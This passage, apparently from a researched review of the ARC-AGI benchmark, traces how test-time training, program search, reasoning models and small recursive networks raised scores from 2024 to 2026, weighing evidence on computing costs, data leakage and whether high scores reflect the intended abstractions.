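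Without the transformed versions, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles. It solved 11 fewer when trained on single pairs instead of small puzzles with one output hidden. With one adapter for all the puzzles, it solved 7 fewer, so resetting between puzzles helped more here than it did for the ARChitects. Akyürek and colleagues had also used these 80 puzzles to choose settings such as the learning rate, which may have slightly inflated the full method's score.

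On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, test-time training and voting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. Starting from Li and colleagues' transduction model raised the score to 53.0%, and adding their program-writing model raised it to as much as 62.8%. This was slightly above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues measured for online workers.

The joint system scored 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles, a drop of 15 points and the largest of any entry on the organisers' list. Berman's score fell by about 5 points between the two sets, and Greenblatt's did not fall. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the semi-private puzzles differ more from what the model had trained on, and acknowledge that the original Llama may have seen the public ones. Either way, the public scores in this section probably overstate how well the trained systems handle new puzzles.

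### Comparing frozen and adapting networks

The organisers' technical report argues that test-time training is important, noting that no direct-prediction system with frozen weights had scored above 11%. The two leading systems scored about five times that.

This comparison controls for output type, since all the systems predicted grids rather than writing programs, but not for model size, earlier training, voting or the amount of computation. The 11% figure also looks too low. Cole and Osman's large model scored 18% on the private puzzles with frozen weights and voting, and Li and colleagues' transduction model scored the same without test-time training. However, *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports that language models stayed below 10% even after fine-tuning on ARC tasks, so ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably get a frozen model even to 11%.

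Comparisons within one system are more informative. Test-time training raised the score of Cole and Osman's base model from 13% to 39% on the private puzzles, with voting in both cases. It raised the score of the ARChitects' model from 18.3% to 44.5% on the public ones, with voting in neither. Each comparison used the same starting model, so model size and earlier training can't explain the gain of about 26 points. Extra computation might explain some of it, because neither test let the frozen model use the same amount of computing time in another way. But voting is an obvious way to use that time, and in MindsAI's tests voting alone scored far below test-time training with voting.

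So the test-time weight updates contributed a lot to the scores. It is less clear how much of that contribution depended on knowledge that people had supplied.

### Practice puzzles and chosen symmetries

Both leading teams trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, which resembles the bulk practice that Chollet had called cheating. MindsAI's generators produced puzzles on typical ARC themes such as repairing symmetrical patterns, counting and extending shapes. Cole and Osman argue that this training teaches the core knowledge that Chollet allows, along with habits such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every example pair. They deny that it leaks memorised solutions.

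The ARChitects wrote that other datasets might contain the same types of problem as the evaluation puzzles, a risk they called "conceptual leakage". They tested this concern in the follow-up paper by training only on RE-ARC, which supplies new grids for the public training puzzles but no new rules. Their score of 71.6% comes from that model, which also solved 73.3% of ConceptARC, a dataset no longer in its training data. This is fairly strong evidence that a high score on the public puzzles doesn't require practice on synthetic puzzles with new rules.

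The other evidence is mixed. Akyürek and colleagues were surprised that their model did better after test-time training when they left out the puzzles a language model had written. But ARC Prize reports that the joint system improved after training on 400,000 synthetic puzzles. MindsAI's table also suggests that extra training helps, although it doesn't separate the effect of training from that of model size.

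The symmetries helped in a different way. People noticed that an ARC rule usually still makes sense after a rotation or a change of colours, and they built this into the training, the voting and the choice of answers. This isn't true of tasks in general, and a system that reads handwritten digits would make mistakes if it treated an upside-down 6 as another 6. In the test by Akyürek and colleagues, the model solved 5 puzzles before test-time training, 13 after test-time training without the transformations, and 29 with them. The transformations therefore accounted for 16 of the 24 extra puzzles.

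The team also tested the method outside ARC, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied tasks, mostly in words, with no common symmetries to exploit. They used an ordinary Llama model without special practice and gave it ten examples of each task. Its average score was 50.5% with the examples in the prompt and 57.8% after test-time training on them. Scores rose sharply on matching brackets but fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating true-or-false expressions. Test-time training can therefore help without ARC-specific preparation, though the average gain of 7 points is much smaller than on ARC, perhaps partly because the model could already do half of these tasks.

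### Forerunners

Test-time training was not new to machine learning. Akyürek and colleagues trace it to Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik's 1992 work on "local learning," in which a system adjusts to each test case using similar examples. In 2020, Yu Sun and colleagues updated an image classifier on each test image. They had no correct label for the image, so they trained the classifier on a side task that needed none. An ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, and Akyürek and colleagues called turning these into practice puzzles their key insight. Cole and Osman regard Akyürek and colleagues' MIT work as a replication of their own. Franzen and colleagues also credit Cole with first suggesting the technique for ARC, and they describe their own method as building on "familiar techniques" that they tailored to the puzzles.

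It is also hard to credit the contest with the idea, because MindsAI was already using an early version of its approach in 2023. Cole and Osman attribute the later record to "more optimizations and extended ARC training". For the highest-scoring team, then, the 22-point rise during the contest came mostly from improving a method it already had.

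## How later results changed the verdict, December 2024 to December 2026

When ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners in December 2024, it revised its view, saying that progress towards general intelligence was no longer stalled but that new ideas were still needed. It credited the contest's gains to "three major new categories of approaches": program search guided by deep learning, test-time training, and combinations of the two. These approaches were at most new to ARC, where MindsAI had been using test-time training since 2023.

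ARC Prize thought new ideas were still needed because no team had reached the 85% target after five months of intense work with a million-dollar prize pool on offer. That is weak evidence, since the teams might have run out of time or computing power. Two weeks later OpenAI passed 85% on the semi-private puzzles, using far more computing power than the contest allowed.

### Two leaderboards, a thousandfold difference in budget

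The organisers also argued, from two similar scores, that algorithms matter more than computing power. The best contest score was 55.5%, and Berman led the separate leaderboard for commercial models with 53.6%, although entrants there could use about 1,000 times as much computing power.

However, the scores come from different sets of puzzles, which may not be equally difficult. The leading contest teams retrained their own models on the hidden puzzles, while Greenblatt and Berman only prompted commercial models. The commercial leaderboard offered no prizes, so it probably attracted less work.

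Computing power clearly mattered within a single method. At Greenblatt's rate of 3 points per doubling, a thousandfold increase would add about 30 points, though he doubted the trend would hold that far. Li and colleagues' combined system scored only 19% when cut down to fit the contest's limits. The near-tie therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a good method can make up for a very large difference in budget. Either careful engineering or a new idea can produce such a method.

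### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. ARC Prize tested a preview version on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The model scored 75.7% at the cheaper of two settings and 87.5% at the other, which used about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 per puzzle, which implies roughly $3,400 for the other. It later raised its estimates about tenfold.

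Extra computing power added 12 points to o3's score over about seven and a half doublings, or 1.6 points per doubling. Even o3's cheaper setting beat Berman by 22 points. At the first cost estimate, that setting stayed within the leaderboard's spending limit, so the lead would reflect a better model. At the later estimate, it was well over the limit, and some of the lead may have come from spending more.

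Chollet had said in June that existing technology had plateaued, but he now called o3 a genuine breakthrough that could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. He guessed that it searched over possible chains of thought, much as a program search tries candidate programs, but OpenAI had not published how it worked. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on the next year's contest, still describes a chain of thought as a program written in natural language. It ranks the development of this kind of reasoning alongside the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. On this view, the biggest advance of 2024 came from a commercial laboratory, and the contest's winning methods were a smaller advance.

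Calling a chain of thought a program makes Chollet's expectation that program synthesis would be needed very hard to refute, because any text that leads to an answer could then count as a program. Calling Greenblatt's system "neurosymbolic" raises the same difficulty.

OpenAI had trained the tested o3 model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which drew objections from critics including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. The organisers intend those puzzles to teach the core knowledge that the hidden ones require, so training on them was within the rules. The ARChitects and MindsAI had also trained heavily on ARC-like puzzles, so this practice can't easily explain why o3 beat them by 20 points or more. It does make comparisons with language models that lacked such training less fair. Mitchell asked whether o3 used the abstractions that the puzzles were meant to test or reached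 the right grids in some other way.

### What ARC-AGI-2 did to the 2024 methods

The organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) lists four properties that its designers wanted: several rules that interact, steps that depend on earlier steps, rules that apply only under certain conditions in the grid, and symbols whose meaning the puzzle defines. For example, a harder version of the made-up puzzle might include a small key showing which colours fill rows and which fill columns. Between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it.

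The 2024 methods at first scored only a few percent on ARC-AGI-2. People could still solve the puzzles, so the fall from over 50% on ARC-AGI-1 suggests that the methods had depended heavily on the kinds of rules found in the earlier benchmark.

Scores then partly recovered with the same methods. Chollet and colleagues report that the top three entries in the 2025 contest used improved versions of test-time training and ensembling. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won with 24.03% on the private puzzles, ahead of the ARChitects at 16.53% and MindsAI at 12.64%. The fourth-place entry scored 6.67%.

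NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 entry and added a lot of synthetic data. Nguyen and Trinh write that its solver kept the ARChitects' small vocabulary, test-time training, depth-first search and scoring in several views. Before test-time training, NVARC trained its 4-billion-weight model on 3.26 million examples, nearly nine times as many as the ARChitects used in 2024. About 90% of the puzzles underlying those examples were synthetic.

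This is probably the clearest case of engineering in the record. The ARChitects themselves, who came second, made a bigger change by replacing their cell-by-cell model with one that fills in masked parts of a grid and repeatedly revises its answer.

More training puzzles did not always raise scores. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a generator for 12,000 rules, no two of which behaved the same on a fixed set of test grids, and produced 95,993 puzzles. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private puzzles. Further training on 1,920 real ARC puzzles raised this to 31.72%, but a model trained on the real and synthetic puzzles together scored 28.61%. The synthetic puzzles may have been too unlike the real ones. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

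Program search also struggled on ARC-AGI-2. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of experiments that ended with a score of 1.67% on the semi-private puzzles. Berman found that many of the rules were too complex to express neatly in Python, so he kept his evolutionary search but had the model write instructions in plain English, which a second model call carried out on the demonstration inputs. Imbue later scored 95% with evolved code, which suggests that the models of 2025 were a bigger obstacle than Python.

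Even search without neural networks improved. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports that a purely symbolic solver scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combining it with NVARC's solver gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh averaged 29.12% over three runs of NVARC's released solver alone, so the symbolic part may have added only two or three points.

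### Small networks without pretraining

Two of the three main paper awards in 2025 went to systems that used no pretrained language model. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the ARChitects' 2024 model. It keeps a current answer y and a list of working values z. For a puzzle x, it repeats

z ← f(x, y, z)

several times, where f is the network, and then uses z to update y. It goes through this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes. Chollet and colleagues give its scores as 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

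CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. Training searches for the shortest complete description of the grids, made up of a rule and corrections for any cells it gets wrong. In the made-up puzzle, "fill the row", with a position and a colour for each grid, is shorter than a list of every cell. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, taking about 20 minutes per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

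CompressARC is a strong candidate for what Chollet had asked for, because it adapts to each puzzle without training on any others. Its designers supplied some knowledge, though, by building symmetries into the network. The Tiny Recursive Model is a weaker candidate because, although it starts from scratch, it trains on a collection of ARC puzzles.

Its recursive design may also matter less than its scores suggest. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the public puzzles, including the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles. This fairly ordinary network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, almost the same as the recursive model. Training on the demonstration pairs, the central technique of 2024, could therefore explain much of both systems' performance.

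The organisers grouped nearly all of this work under the term "refinement loop", which means repeatedly improving a program or model on one task using a feedback signal. ARC Prize (2025) even wrote that "refinement is intelligence". The term covers test-time training, Berman's search, the Tiny Recursive Model and long chains of thought. It also covers Greenblatt's repair step and MindsAI's 2023 entry, so this family of methods existed before the organisers named it.

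### Right answers and intended rules

Mitchell's group took up her question about o3 in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025). They tested reasoning models on ConceptARC, whose puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. The models received the grids as text or images, with or without access to Python, and had to state the rule as well as produce the output. The researchers then judged whether each rule was wrong, correct but unintended, or the one the puzzle's designer intended.

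With text, the best models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended abstraction much less often than people's did. In the made-up puzzle, for example, if black is 0 and the other colours are higher numbers, "copy the largest number across its row" gives the correct output without using the idea of a coloured cell extending into a line. With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although they often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it.

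The finding is not conclusive, because the stated rule may not be the one the model used. It is still a reason not to treat a high score as proof of abstraction. The same caution applies to the best contest entries of 2024, which produced grids without stating any rule.

The organisers found a different reason for caution when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct ARC colours for those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training.

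They argue that if the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, a reasoning model trained on plenty of public material can do well on the hidden ones without having memorised them. They don't accuse Google of obtaining the hidden puzzles, and they could not say whether the training on public material was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. The example proves exposure, but it is little evidence of the size of the advantage, because the colour code doesn't reveal the rules of unseen puzzles.

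### Accuracy as engineering, efficiency as science

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that the accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 was now mainly a matter of engineering, while the efficiency gap still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". This was a large concession, because in June 2024 they had said that new ideas were needed to reach the target at all.

They argued that reasoning models could now reliably automate any kind of task if the training data covered the relevant knowledge and there was a way to check answers. ARC puzzles allow such checks because a solver can test a rule on the demonstration pairs. The start-up Poetiq wrote software that used this check. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the software has a commercial model write code for a puzzle, runs the code, has the model fix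 the errors, and combines several runs. Greenblatt had done much the same in 2024 with a weaker model. In February 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* set a new record for commercial models.

The costs show why the organisers treated efficiency separately:

| System | Hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
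| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 record | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Poetiq's software added 23 points for 38 times the cost. The February record was three times NVARC's score, at nearly 200 times the cost.

"Efficiency" can also mean how little a system must learn beforehand, which is closer to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. A solver that is cheap to run may still have needed millions of practice puzzles. The organisers seem to have meant both, since they also wrote that machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations remained science fiction.

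### The results of 4 December 2026

Eleven months later, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, teams had to reach the target within the contest's limits on computing power, which Nguyen and Trinh give as 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors for all 240 hidden puzzles. So these teams closed the gap in cost as well as accuracy. Either the organisers were right in January and somebody found a new idea afterwards, or engineering was enough for low-cost solutions too. The scores don't show which is true, or how much practice the winning systems needed.

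Faisal credits the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", both of which entrants were already using in 2024, but does not explain how Chen's system works. Effort also increased, with the 2026 contests on ARC-AGI-2 and its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3, drawing 8,466 teams in total, compared with 1,455 for the single contest of 2025.

Nguyen and Trinh had tested known methods on the same hardware the month before. Their best version of NVARC's solver, which used test-time training, averaged 33.06% on the semi-private puzzles. They did better with open reasoning models whose weights stayed fixed during the run. The score of one model with 27 billion weights rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly because they rationed its thinking time so that every puzzle got a long first attempt.

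They also had this model write a program after each answer and ran the program on the demonstration pairs. This combined direct prediction with program synthesis, as Li and colleagues had done in 2024. On the public puzzles with no time limit, the original model scored 49.86% with two direct attempts and 54.03% when it could also use programs. A larger model, from which they removed some components to save memory, reached 56.67% with a tool for checking programs.

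Better base models and careful use of the hardware account for most of these gains. The best score was still about 35 points below Chen's, though the two were measured on different sets of hidden puzzles, so the winner must have done something considerably more effective. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is slightly above Nguyen and Trinh's best average for NVARC's solver, which uses a model about 50 times as large.

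Commercial models are now tested on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard test with 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% on that test, and 100% when it uses software that carries its reasoning from one move to the next.
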